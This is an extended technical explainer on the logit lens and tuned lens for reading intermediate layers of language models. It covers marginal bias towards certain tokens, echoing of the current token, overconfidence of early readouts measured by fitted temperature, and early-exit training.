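If a readout makes the same mistake on every text, the mistake shows up in averages. Belrose and colleagues looked for such mistakes by comparing the average probability that the readout and the final layer assign to each word over a large sample of text.

### Measuring marginal bias

Take the probability that the logit lens at some layer gives to a word v, and average it over every position in the sample. Call the result q(v), and call the same average for the final layer p(v). The marginal bias is the KL divergence between the two sets of averages:

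marginal bias = sum over all words v of p(v) log₂( p(v) / q(v) )

The bias is zero only if the readout and the final layer give every word the same average probability. Suppose the vocabulary has two words, A and B. The final layer gives each an average of 0.5, while the readout gives A an average of 0.99 and B an average of 0.01. The bias is 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.01), or about 2.3 bits. B adds 2.8 bits and A subtracts 0.5, so the measure mostly reflects words to which the readout gives too little probability.

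Belrose and colleagues found a bias of around 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, even though they used the version of the lens that keeps the network's last layer. A bias of this size means that the readout's average probability for the words the final layer uses is typically 16 to 32 times too small.

For comparison, the bias between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model from the same family about 75 times larger, was 0.0068 bits. That means a word's average probability typically differed by about 10% between the two. Even a weak language model gets the overall proportions of words roughly right, while the early readouts of a much stronger one are far off.

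Averaging can hide errors in a readout but cannot create them, because the KL divergence between two averaged distributions is never larger than the average of the divergences at individual positions. The GPT-Neo readouts in those layers must therefore diverge from the final output by at least 4 to 5 bits on average across positions, and probably by more.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites these 2023 results when it warns that the logit lens favours some tokens and is unreliable in early layers.

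### Common words lose out

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* compares average probabilities word by word in Pythia 6.9B, with the vocabulary sorted by frequency. In early layers, the logit lens gives frequent words far less probability than the final layer does, and the gap closes with depth. The readout's top guess in early layers is usually a word outside the 1,000 most frequent. The paper attributes this to the size of that group, which contains tens of thousands of tokens, so a readout that fails to decode the state will usually pick one of them.

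A readout that spread its average probability evenly over GPT-Neo's 50,257 tokens would have about the same marginal bias as the 4 to 5 bits measured for GPT-Neo. In the Wikipedia text that the study used, the ten most frequent tokens make up roughly 25% of all tokens, the next 90 about 18%, the next 900 about 19%, and the rest about 38%. The even readout would give the top ten only 0.02% between them. The differences between these four groups alone would produce a bias of nearly 4 bits, and the differences within each group would add to it. The measurement proves that common words get too little probability, but it cannot establish that the readout favours a few particular words.

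Published examples of readouts are better evidence that particular words are favoured. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) decodes the states of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, on an encyclopedia article about the Fourier transform. Somewhere in the middle layers, the top guess is "itself" at "chord", "into" and "intensities", and the word fragment "lenker" at "into" and "of". *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) shows a similar pattern in Huginn-3.5B, which runs the same group of layers many times. On the first pass, the list of top words after the last of its four blocks begins with "heavier" and "colleges" in all three examples. By the eighth pass, the lists differ between examples. Word preferences can also distort readouts of images. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), "dog" scored higher than "cat" on pictures of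 cats.

These are only a few examples, but with tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary, the same odd word would rarely appear at unrelated positions by chance. A component shared by all states at a layer would easily produce this repetition. When the unembedding is applied, that component contributes to each word's score, so any word whose output vector points the same way gets the same increase on every text.

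The length of a word's output vector may matter too. Lopardo and colleagues found that in OLMo-1B, after 10,000 training steps, this length increases with a word's frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then decreases for the most common words. When a state points in an unrelated direction, a longer output vector gives a logit further from zero, so words of middling frequency are more likely to have the highest logit.

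A readout's treatment of common words also depends on where the model stores word frequency. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, compared GPT-2's average final predictions with the word frequencies in its training text. The KL divergence between the two was only 0.14 in all four model sizes. When they removed the constant that the final LayerNorm adds, the divergence rose to 0.83 in the smallest model but to just 0.17 in the two largest.

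The logit lens applies that constant at every layer, so early readouts of the smallest GPT-2 receive the full push towards common words. In the larger models, most of the push comes from elsewhere. If it comes from the last layers, as it does through the outlier coordinates in Pythia 12B, early readouts don't include it.

### Readouts that repeat the current word

In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the readouts often wrongly repeat the current token. In BLOOM 560M, they give this token a very high probability at many layers and positions.

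This probably happens because both models use the same matrix for input and output, so whatever remains of the current token's embedding raises that token's own logit. Suppose word A has the vector (3, 0) and word B has the vector (0, 3). After the model reads A, the state is (3, 0), and the logits are 9 for A and 0 for B. If the early layers then add (0, 2) as evidence that B comes next, the logits become 9 and 6, so the readout still returns A despite substantial evidence for B.

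Lys and colleagues measured how long the readout favours the current token in Gemma-2-2B, which also uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Across 1,000 text sequences, the next token began to appear in the readout's top five more often than the current token only around layer 17 of 26. The depth of the switch varies by word. In the Fourier article, "musical" stays on top until layer 20, while "chord" is replaced by "itself" at layer 11 and by the correct next word, "into", at layer 18. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B show a similar switch at different depths when measured by cosine similarity.

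The embedding is harder to recognise in models with separate input and output matrices. *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) reports that early layers of such models are much easier to read through the input matrix, and later layers through the unembedding. The current word and the predicted word often coexist in the state at every depth, so the tool blends the two matrices in proportion to depth, weighting them equally at the middle of the network.

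This suggests that the echo and some of the oddly favoured words have the same cause. In an untied model, input and output vectors can be nearly unrelated, as they are in OLMo-1B. The unembedding would then turn a leftover input embedding into whichever words happen to have output vectors in a similar direction.

Early readouts don't always echo the input token when a model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. GPT-2 shares this matrix, yet *interpreting GPT* reports that its early readouts almost never look like the input. They are often simple guesses about the next word and just as often "weird nonsense like 'Garland'". The current token still frequently ranks in the hundreds or low thousands out of about 50,000. GPT-2's first layer apparently removes or outweighs enough of the embedding to keep the current token out of the top guesses.

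Lys and colleagues trained models of 150 million parameters that could learn where to weaken the skip connection, and scores on four benchmarks rose by 0.3 to 0.8 points. This small gain suggests that the leftover embedding does the model itself little if any harm, even at depths where it dominates the readout.

### Betting against a readout

Belrose and colleagues concluded from the bias that successive readouts do not behave like the beliefs of a rational agent updating on evidence, because such beliefs should not move in a direction that someone could predict in advance. Yudkowsky (2007) explains in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* that the expected probability after seeing the evidence must equal the probability before seeing it, so someone who expects tomorrow's evidence to raise their estimate on average should raise it today.

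*The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) gives a numerical example. An analyst who does not know the chance of success in some trial starts with an average estimate of 1/2 and considers running two trials. The analyst assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to zero, one and two successes. These results would make the estimate 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 respectively, and the weighted average is again 1/2. The analyst can expect to learn something but cannot predict in which direction the estimate will move.

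If the readout at some layer were a rational belief and the final output its later revision, the two would give each word the same average probability over many texts. The marginal bias would therefore be zero.

In the two-word example, the readout gives B an average probability of 1%, and the final layer gives it 50%. Suppose someone sells tickets that pay $1 if the next word is B, and prices each ticket at the readout's probability for B. If the final layer's averages match the real word frequencies, a buyer who never looks at the text pays an average of 1 cent per ticket and gets back an average of 50 cents. The buyer can do this at every position, so the expected profit grows without limit.

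Early readouts that give B too little probability on every text make an error that could be corrected without considering the text at all, so unfinished computation does not excuse it. Unfinished computation might excuse errors that depend on the details of a text, if the later layers mostly finish a calculation on a text the model already has. An agent that lacks time to think is not irrational merely because further thinking would change its beliefs.

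A better reply is that the observer computes the readout, and the next layer receives the state itself rather than the lens's probabilities. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that the logit lens shows what information is present in a state, which may differ from what the model uses or will output. nostalgebraist gave a similar warning in 2020, calling the lens one way of extracting information among others. An observer can also reduce the bias by adding a constant to a copy of the state before reading it, which leaves the model unchanged, so the bias is poor evidence that the model is irrational.

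The reply is a successful defence of the model, but Belrose and colleagues argued only that we cannot interpret the logit lens's successive outputs as belief updating. Anyone who treats the lens as just an instrument already accepts this.

The bias still matters when tracking one word's probability across layers. If the probability rises from 1% at layer 20 to 30% at layer 30, this text may have led the network to favour the word, or the readout's bias against the word may have shrunk, as it does on every text. Comparing the rise with the word's average rise over many other texts would help distinguish these explanations.

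### Why zero bias is not enough

Zero marginal bias means only that a readout's average probabilities match the final layer's. Imagine a readout that ignores its input and always returns those averages. It has zero marginal bias but contains no information about the text. Suppose the final layer gives A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on half of all texts, and 0.1 and 0.9 on the other half. The readout always returns 0.5 and 0.5, so it is 0.53 bits away from the final output on every text. For GPT-2, a table of word frequencies would come close to being such a readout, given the divergence of 0.14 that Kobayashi and colleagues measured.

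A readout that always echoed the current token with certainty would also have little marginal bias. It would give each word an average probability almost equal to its frequency, because nearly every token in a text is also the next token for the position before it. Yet anyone who could see the current word could easily win bets against this readout, since "the", for example, hardly ever follows "the". Rational belief requires the average probability to match the frequency within every group of texts that can be distinguished from the state, while marginal bias compares them only across all texts together.

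Some bias towards frequent words is reasonable, because word frequency is the best basis for a guess when there is little information about a text. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, studied this bias in the final predictions of five models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model 50,000 short passages and counted a token as a hub if it was among the ten most likely continuations of at least 100 passages. In every model, at least one token was in the top ten for more than 10,000 passages. The leading hubs were words such as "the" and "and", along with commas and line breaks.

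These preferences help the models predict the next token. On one dataset, Pythia's top guess was right 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% of the time when it was not. The hubs also reflect the word frequencies of the kind of text being read. On passages from that dataset, how often a token appeared in Pythia's top ten had a rank correlation of 0.71 with its frequency in the dataset, but only 0.25 with its frequency in a collection of books. Hubs appear from the start of training and match word frequencies more closely as training goes on.

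Nielsen and colleagues contrast these with "nuisance hubs", which arise from geometry alone. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, random points lie at nearly the same distance from one another, so a point slightly closer to the centre becomes the nearest neighbour of many others. They prove that this effect cannot produce hubs in a model's word probabilities unless the predictions approach a uniform distribution. The proof does not depend on which layer the state comes from, so it should also apply to the logit lens. If so, the words that early readouts wrongly favour must have another source, such as a component shared by all states.

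The study also suggests two tests of whether an early readout favours a word for a good reason. The word should turn out to be correct at least about as often as other guesses, and the readout should favour it more in the kinds of text where it is common. "The" could plausibly pass both tests, but "lenker" seems unlikely to pass either.

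## Are early readouts overconfident?

An early readout can give every word the right probability on average and still put far too much probability on its guesses for particular texts. To call it overconfident, we have to say whether we are comparing its probabilities with the word that actually comes next or with the final layer's distribution.

In early layers, a readout can be calibrated and still differ greatly from the final output. *Darkness Visible* (2026) measures how often the logit lens's top guess is correct in a 12-layer language model, over 204,800 tokens. The figure is 3.0% after the first layer, 10.8% after the seventh and 39.0% at the end. A calibrated readout of the first layer would therefore give its top guess a probability of about 3% on average. Its KL divergence from the final output would be large, but only because the first layer contains so little information about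 the next token.

A readout that matched the final layer exactly would also have its errors. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) note in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, but that reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning can undo this. When the final layer is calibrated, comparing an early readout with the final layer's probabilities should show about the same overconfidence as comparing it with the actual next tokens. For example, if the early readout's top guess is right 3% of the time, the final layer should also give that guess an average probability of about 3%.

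### Calibration error and fitted temperature

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which uses only the top guess. To compute it, we sort the guesses into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the guesses. Suppose 60 of 100 guesses have a confidence of 0.9 and 42 of them (70%) are right. The other 40 have a confidence of 0.5 and 20 of them are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.12. Because ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, confidence that is too high and confidence that is too low can both give an ECE of 0.12.

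Fitted temperature uses the whole distribution and distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence. We divide all the logits by one number T, which changes the confidence but not the ranking of the words. We choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the actual next word. A T above 1 means the original probabilities were too extreme.

Suppose a readout always gives its preferred word a probability of 88%, from logits of 4 and 2, but that word is right only 73% of the time. Dividing the logits by 2 lowers the probability to 73%, so the fitted temperature is 2.

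Mattei and Loureiro derive an equation that shows the direction without any fitting:

slope of the cross-entropy with respect to 1/T = T × (cross-entropy − average entropy)

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and it equals the cross-entropy we would get if the readout's probabilities were correct. At the fitted temperature, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to temperature is zero, so the average entropy equals the cross-entropy. If the cross-entropy is higher than the average entropy at T = 1, the readout is overconfident, and raising the temperature will lower the cross-entropy. The cross-entropy is convex in 1/T, so it has only one minimum, provided that the readout gets at least one word wrong.

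The 88% readout has an entropy of 0.37 nats and a cross-entropy of 0.67. At a temperature of 2, both are 0.58. The same check works if we replace the actual words with the final layer's probabilities.

A miscalibrated readout can still pass the check. One temperature for a whole layer corrects only the average, so the readout could be overconfident on half of all texts and underconfident on the other half.

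### A spread-out readout can still be overconfident

Descriptions of the logit lens often seem to rule out overconfidence in early layers. Barez and colleagues report that early readouts tend to be diffuse, with exceptions, and *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) describes early predictions that are diffuse and become sharp by the output. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looks only at answers to which the final layer assigns at least 95% probability. Even for these, readouts stay diffuse through roughly the first 80% of the layers, with match rates below 25%.

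However, a readout can be diffuse and overconfident at once. For example, with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, a readout might share 94% of its probability equally among 256 favoured tokens and the remaining 6% equally among the others. Its top guess gets less than 0.4%, and its entropy is 8.8 bits, about the same as an even choice among 450 tokens. This prediction looks very cautious, but its cross-entropy is 14.1 bits if the next token is one of the 256 only half the time. The fitted temperature is then 1.5, which brings the entropy and the cross-entropy both to about 13 bits.

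ECE would barely reflect this overconfidence, because the top guess has a probability of 0.37% and would be right about 0.2% of the time, a gap of under 0.2 percentage points. The readout is overconfident because it leaves too little probability for the other 65,280 tokens. A persistent bias towards certain words, like the one in the previous section, could easily produce this pattern.

Early readouts are not always diffuse. In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Caso and colleagues (2025) computed the entropy of each layer's readout in 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. In the GPT models, entropy starts high and falls gradually. In the Llama models, it starts low, stays high through a long middle stretch, and falls at the end. Within a family, models of different sizes have similar profiles when depth is measured as a fraction of the total. Entropy alone can't establish which readouts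 are overconfident, because that also depends on how accurate they are. If the low-entropy readouts at the start of the Llama models predict the next word as poorly as early readouts usually do, they must be badly overconfident.

### What normalisation does to a weak state

The final normalisation is one likely cause of the overconfidence, because it discards a state's length. RMSNorm without learned weights maps both (3, 1) and (0.3, 0.1) to about (1.34, 0.45). In the earlier two-word example, the readout therefore assigns A a probability of 71% for both states, even though the second carries a tenth of the evidence.

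The full network would treat the two states differently. Suppose the later layers add (3, 0) on half of all texts and (0, 3) on the other half. Starting from (0.3, 0.1), the final probability of A is 80% on the first half and 22% on the second, or 51% on average. Starting from (3, 1), it is 76% and 43%, or 60% on average. The logit lens gives 71% for both states, so it is overconfident about both, and more so about (0.3, 0.1), because the later layers can easily reverse A's small lead there.

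A similar calculation for a full vocabulary shows why the result can look diffuse. Even a state whose direction has nothing to do with the next word produces logits of full size after normalisation, however weak it was originally. Suppose the logits of V words follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. In nats, and for a large vocabulary,

entropy ≈ ln V − σ²/2

cross-entropy ≈ ln V + σ²/2

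Suppose the logits for 50,000 words are pure noise with a standard deviation (σ) of 2, and normalisation has kept that noise at full size. The entropy is then 8.8 nats, the same as for an even choice among about 6,800 words. The cross-entropy is 12.8 nats, 2 nats worse than giving every word the same probability.

*TriLens* (2026), a version of the lens that detects false statements from the entropy of readouts, applies the final normalisation to the whole stream and separately to the output of each attention or MLP block. A block's output may be much smaller than the stream, yet normalisation brings both to the same size.

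Other studies, including one by Ali and colleagues, define the readout without the final normalisation. The unembedding would then give A a probability of 88% for (3, 1) but only 55% for (0.3, 0.1). This readout can easily be underconfident in early layers, where the residual stream vector is short, so its confidence results are hard to compare with those from the normalised version.

Normalisation doesn't necessarily make early readouts overconfident. If the later layers usually added evidence for whatever the early state already favoured, reading that state at full strength would be about right. We therefore need to measure the temperature at each depth.

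### Fitted temperatures in a recurrent model

Ha, Khuat and Nguyen (2026) made such measurements in *Beyond Depth Truncation* while studying a different problem. Researchers often judge how much a model uses its depth by running only its first few layers and measuring how much worse its predictions get. Ha and colleagues suspected that part of this decline came from giving the output step states it had never received in training. The logit lens cuts a network short in the same way, so their results apply directly to early readouts.

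They mainly tested Sona, their own 543-million-parameter model for mathematical text. Sona runs 16 ordinary layers, then applies one block four times and a second block four times. During training it always ran all eight block applications. The team stopped it after one, two, four or eight of them and fitted a temperature at each stopping point, using 200 mathematical documents held out from training.

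Before further training, the fitted temperatures were 1.47, 1.44 and 1.44 after one, two and four applications, and 1.02 after all eight. On non-mathematical text, the first three were higher, from 1.58 to 1.63, and the last was 1.00. Across these measurements and two later versions of the model, every shortened run had a temperature between 1.38 and 1.63, and only the full runs came close to 1. Ha and colleagues describe this as a sudden change rather than a gradual drift, with the output step calibrated at the depth where it was trained and about equally overconfident at every other depth.

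The position of the step is uncertain because there are no measurements between four and eight applications. The second block begins with the fifth application, and the temperature could fall as soon as that block starts or only at the end.

Overconfidence accounts for a good part of the extra loss from stopping early. In a fine-tuned version of Sona, the loss was 2.64 nats per token after one application and 1.22 after eight, a gap of 1.43. Refitting the temperature at each depth reduced the gap to 1.06. Ha and colleagues therefore attribute 25.6% of the original gap to miscalibration. They call this a lower bound, because a single temperature cannot correct other faults, such as a shift in the average logits.

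After one application, a temperature of 1.45 lowered the loss from 2.64 to 2.26 nats. By the entropy check, the average entropy at that temperature must also be roughly 2.26 nats. Raising the temperature spreads out a distribution and increases its entropy. The original readout therefore had an average entropy below roughly 2.26 nats but a loss of 2.64.

Ha and colleagues also split the same gap by repeating the first application eight times. This lowered the loss from 2.64 to 1.96 nats, closing 47.9% of the gap, although the model ran no new kind of step. Using four different iterations of the first block instead of one gave a slightly worse loss of 2.00, and adding the second block in its normal place closed the remaining 54.8%. They attribute the 47.9% to the number of applications, which brings the stream closer to the state that the output step normally receives. That interpretation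 seems too strong, because a repeated block still computes something each time it runs. The 47.9% overlaps with the share due to miscalibration, so the two can't be added.

The loss clearly depended on more than the number of applications run. Running only the last two of the eight gave a loss of 1.94, while running the last four gave 2.36.

### Training at several depths

If the overconfidence comes from training at a single depth, training at several should remove it. Ha and colleagues trained three copies of Sona for another 1,000 steps, from the same weights and on the same data. The first copy always ran all eight applications. The second ran a random number of iterations of each block, but always used both blocks. The third stopped after a random number of applications between one and eight, as in the test.

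| Version of Sona | T after 1 application | T after 2 | T after 4 | T after all 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 1.47 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 more steps at fixed depth | 1.43 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.03 |
| 1,000 steps, random iterations within each block | 1.41 | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.03 |
| 1,000 steps, stopping after a random number of applications | 1.07 | 1.03–1.07 | 1.03–1.07 | 1.03 |

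Only the last version lost its overconfidence. Miscalibration's share of the gap fell from 29.9% to 5.1%, compared with 27.3% after training at fixed depth and 34.0% after varying the iterations within each block. The copy with varying iterations trained at different depths, but never on states that had passed through the first block alone. Varying the depth was not enough, because the output step had to train on the kind of state the team would later test it on. The successful version also shows that the second block isn't needed for a temperature near 1.

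The percentages understate the change, because the gap shrank from 1.40 nats to 0.12. In absolute terms, the part due to miscalibration fell from about 0.42 nats to less than 0.01. The loss after a single application fell from about 2.84 to 1.70, far more than any change of temperature could have achieved, so the training must have changed what the early state contained or how it was encoded, as well as the confidence of the predictions read from it. The training also raised the full model's loss from 1.44 to 1.58.

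Ha and colleagues also compared three models that differed only in the depths used in training, and fixed their predictions before running the experiment. The first model always trained at depth eight, the second at depths from one to eight, and the third at depths from five to eight. After 6,000 steps, the fitted temperature varied across the tested depths by 0.37 in the first model, 0.01 in the second and 0.21 in the third. Although the third model had trained at several depths, it was still overconfident at depths one, two and four, which it had never used in training.

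In the fixed-depth model, the variation was only 0.10 after 1,500 steps and 0.23 after 3,000. The mismatch therefore grew with training, as we would expect if the output step were specialising in one kind of state.

Huginn-0125, the recurrent model whose odd early guesses included "heavier" and "colleges", gives further support. Its developers varied the number of passes during training, with an average of 32. Ha and colleagues ran it with 1 to 32 passes, and the fitted temperature stayed between 0.94 and 0.99. The model predicted 36% of next tokens correctly after one pass and 71% after 32, but its confidence after one pass was lower to match. These readouts have some help that the logit lens lacks, because even a one-pass run goes through the model's two closing layers before the output step.

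A model does not need to damp small disturbances to its state to have a stable temperature. Huginn also differs from Sona in that its updates shrink from pass to pass and it damps such disturbances, while Sona amplifies them. This might have explained the result, but the successful training run removed Sona's overconfidence even though Sona still amplified disturbances almost as much as before.

### How far does this carry over to ordinary transformers?

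Nearly all transformers train at a single depth, so by the same reasoning, their readouts should be overconfident at every earlier layer. Ha and colleagues tested two small transformers, each with 28 layers. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on general text, the fitted temperature was 1.91 after four layers and 1.03 at full depth. Because the full model was almost perfectly calibrated on this text, unfamiliar text can't explain the high temperature at layer 4. Miscalibration accounted for 16.5% of the loss gap. On mathematical text, the full model was already somewhat overconfident, with a temperature of 1.12. The temperatures look more dependable than the shares of the loss gap, because the paper gives two different shares for mathematical text, 8.0% and 3.3%.

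Qwen3-1.7B is less clear-cut, because its full-depth temperature on general text was already 1.29. But its overconfidence after 7 of 28 layers can be proved from the loss on mathematical text, without fitting a temperature. That loss was 13.25 nats, and the maximum entropy over Qwen3's vocabulary is 11.9 nats, reached when every token is equally probable. The cross-entropy must therefore exceed the readout's entropy. After the temperature correction, the loss was 11.27 nats, only slightly better than giving every token the same probability.

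Overconfidence accounts for only a small part of the error in these models' early readouts. Adjusting the temperature after 14 layers of Qwen2.5-Math reduced the loss only from 9.44 to 9.40 nats. In Sona, a similar adjustment removed more than a quarter of the gap. It helped more there because Sona's shortened runs gave fairly good but overconfident predictions, while the readout halfway through Qwen2.5-Math was so poor that changing its confidence hardly mattered.

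Ha and colleagues did not retrain an ordinary transformer at several depths, so the cause is less certain here than in Sona. Sona applies the same block repeatedly, and its state after one application may resemble its final state much more than a transformer's layer 7 state resembles that transformer's final state. Specialisation of the output step would explain the high temperatures in the Qwen models, but so would normalisation acting on weak or badly aligned states. The two explanations are compatible, since training at one depth does not push early states to suit the normalisation.

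### Overconfidence near the top of the network

Studies that track ECE from layer to layer find overconfidence in the later layers instead. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) applied the logit lens to the 32-layer model Phi-2 on multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy stayed close to the 25% chance level until about layer 22, then rose and levelled off by layer 26. ECE started to climb after layer 25, peaked around layer 28 and fell again towards the output. For a few layers, the readouts were about as accurate as the final layer but considerably more confident than their accuracy justified. Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B showed similar trends.

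*A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) found the same rise and fall in three models that judged whether news articles were real or fake. In the middle layers, accuracy was near zero because the top guess was often an ordinary word rather than one of the answer letters. The correction in the last layers could work very well, as on one dataset where Llama-3-8B finished with 87% accuracy and an ECE of 0.016. The correction failed when another model had rewritten the articles in the style of particular news outlets. Accuracy then fell to between 56% and 69% of its original value, while confidence stayed high.

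This late peak is consistent with the high temperatures that Ha and colleagues found in much earlier layers. A diffuse readout gives its top guess so little probability that its ECE must be small, as in the example with 256 favoured tokens. In later layers, once the top guess receives most of the probability, overconfidence can produce a large ECE.

The last layers can reduce confidence through normalisation without changing the answer. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier work on "entropy neurons", final-layer neurons that write mostly along directions with no direct effect on the logits. Writing along these directions makes the state longer, so normalisation shrinks its other components. If the two-word example gains a third coordinate of this kind, the state (3, 1, 0) gives A 75%, while (3, 1, 6) gives it 63%. A readout taken before the last layers add the 6 would be overconfident by 12 points,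 even if the first two coordinates were already final.

Entropy neurons explain at most part of the correction in Phi-2. Removing the directions that least affect the unembedding's output left accuracy largely unchanged, but improved calibration at some layers and worsened it at others. Joshi and colleagues also averaged the directions of the last three layers' updates, and adding a small amount of this average to the residual stream lowered the ECE. The averaged direction was not mainly made up of directions that barely affect the unembedding's output. The method did not carry over to Mistral or Llama-2, so calibration in the last layers may work differently from model to model.

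### Where early readouts are underconfident

An early readout can look underconfident when we measure its confidence in the model's final answer rather than in its own top guess. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured confidence this way in *Beyond the Final Layer*, for eight model families in more than 100 languages. At each layer, they compared the probability given to the final layer's answer with how often that answer was right. If the final answer is right 61% of the time and an early layer gives it a probability of 1%, the readout is underconfident in that answer by 60 percentage points, although it may be overconfident in its own top guess.

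Measured this way, calibration in English improved steadily up to the final layer, without the late peak that Joshi and colleagues found. In most other languages it was best a few layers before the end, from about layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3, and then got worse. Llama 3's final layer had an ECE of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in 14 other languages, where it tended to be underconfident. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the last layers specialise in English, to the detriment of other languages. For these languages, a readout from slightly before the end gives a better estimate of whether the final answer is right, even though it matches the final distribution less closely.

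In *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate their own answers from 0 to 9, and read the rating from several layers. The best-calibrated estimates came from the last few layers. For Llama 3 8B on a set of trivia questions, averaging the logits of those layers gave an ECE of 1.7%, compared with 18.8% for the last layer alone. Because the model gives this rating after answering, the result provides little evidence about ordinary next-word readouts, but it is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the last layer is not always the best source of a confidence estimate.

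The evidence is even more varied outside language models. Joshi and colleagues contrast their findings with a 2024 study of image classifiers by Wang and Zhang, in which predictions from the middle layers were better calibrated than those from the last layers. That study trained a separate linear classifier for each layer, so its middle layers had an advantage they wouldn't have under the logit lens.

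In models for tabular data, *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports that from the middle layers onwards, the original output step ranks cases as well as output steps trained for each layer. But its balanced accuracy, which depends on where the boundary between classes falls, is much lower. The paper calls this poor calibration, but temperature can't explain it, because dividing the logits by T never changes which class has the highest logit. The readout must instead be shifted towards some classes, which is closer to marginal bias than to overconfidence.

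### Training early outputs directly

Early-exit models save time by stopping at an early layer and outputting its readout when the prediction seems reliable, so a confidently wrong readout becomes an error in the output. Schuster and colleagues introduced a well-known version, CALM, in 2022. They trained it on a weighted average of the losses at all layers and had it stop computing a token once a confidence score passed a threshold. They set the threshold on separate data to limit how much worse the output could be than the full model's. LayerSkip, from researchers at Meta in 2024, skips later layers more often than early ones during training and adds a loss on the early outputs. Every layer's output is computed with the model's usual output step.

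Either method rewards calibrated early readouts, which ordinary training does not. Once the loss includes an early readout's cross-entropy, training favours any change that brings the scale of its logits closer to the one their fitted temperature would give. Ha and colleagues' successful training run worked the same way, but used the loss at one randomly chosen depth per step instead of a sum over all layers.

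Early-exit models still make confident mistakes. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) examines BERT-large, a 24-layer model, on a task with two possible answers. The first three layers gave most examples probabilities near 50%. The fourth gave the wrong answer a probability above 70% on about 12% of examples, so a fixed threshold can let many errors through at an early layer. This figure alone doesn't establish overconfidence, however. If 60% of all examples received a confidence above 70%, and a fifth of those were wrong, the confident answers would be right 80% of the time, which could be perfectly calibrated.

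Training early outputs can also make the final one worse, as it did in Sona. Ha and colleagues don't know whether varying the depth from the start would avoid this. They propose running their measurements on an ordinary transformer trained with LayerDrop, a 2019 method that skips random layers during training. If the transformer's fitted temperature stayed near 1 at every depth it had trained on, that would be good evidence that ordinary transformers have overconfident early readouts for the same reason as Sona.

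## What does a fitted correction repair?

An affine map, which multiplies a state by a matrix and adds a constant, can correct most causes of the mismatch between early states and the output layer, but it cannot replace computation the network has not yet done. Fitting the best affine map for each layer roughly shows how much of an early readout's error is easy to repair. Researchers can also repeat earlier studies with the corrected readout to see which findings still hold.

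### Building the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues built their correction in two steps. The first adds a learned constant to the logit lens:

Norm[ h(l) + b(l) ] U

The vector b(l) is the same for every text. It serves as the average missing update, but it is trained to give the best word probabilities, so it need not equal that average exactly.

A constant can also make a readout less overconfident. Suppose the states in the two-word example have a third coordinate that the unembedding ignores, and the constant b is (0, 0, 6). The logit lens gives A a probability of 75% for both (3, 1, 0) and (0.3, 0.1, 0), because normalisation discards their lengths. Adding b lowers this to 63% for the first state and 51% for the second, so the state with weaker evidence now gets a less confident prediction.

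No constant can undo a rotation, so the second step adds a learned matrix:

tuned lens at layer l = Norm[ A(l) h(l) + b(l) ] U

Belrose and colleagues call A(l) and b(l) together the translator for layer l. The model's final normalisation and unembedding are unchanged. Both earlier toy networks have exact translators. In the network whose later layers add (0, 3), A is the identity matrix and b is (0, 3). In the network that rotates its state, A is the rotation R and b is zero. In a real network, the later updates vary from text to text in ways that no affine map of the current state can fully reproduce, so some error remains.

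To fit a translator, one runs text through the frozen model and compares the final probabilities p with the lens's probabilities q at each position. Training adjusts A and b to lower the average KL divergence, KL(p ‖ q).

Every translator starts with A as the identity and b as zero, which makes it identical to the logit lens. A penalty on large weights can then limit how far it moves from the logit lens without support from the data. *LatentLens* (2026), for example, writes the map as h + Wh + b with W starting at zero, so weight decay pulls it back towards the logit lens.

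Minimizing this loss also tends to reduce marginal bias. If the constant were added directly to the logits, with one number c(v) for each word, the derivative of the loss with respect to c(v) would be the readout's average probability for v minus the final layer's. At the minimum, the two averages would match for every word, and the bias would be zero. The tuned lens instead adds its constant to the state, which has far fewer coordinates than there are words, so it can reduce the bias but may not remove it.

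The lens is trained to match the model's final probabilities rather than to predict the actual next word, so that it doesn't learn to use information the model ignores. Suppose that on some texts the model ends up giving A and B equal probability, although one coordinate of an early state reveals which is correct. A lens trained on actual words would learn to use that coordinate and would predict the text better than the model does, which would make it a poor guide to the model. When the target is the model's final probabilities, favoring the correct word on these texts doesn't reduce the lens's training loss.

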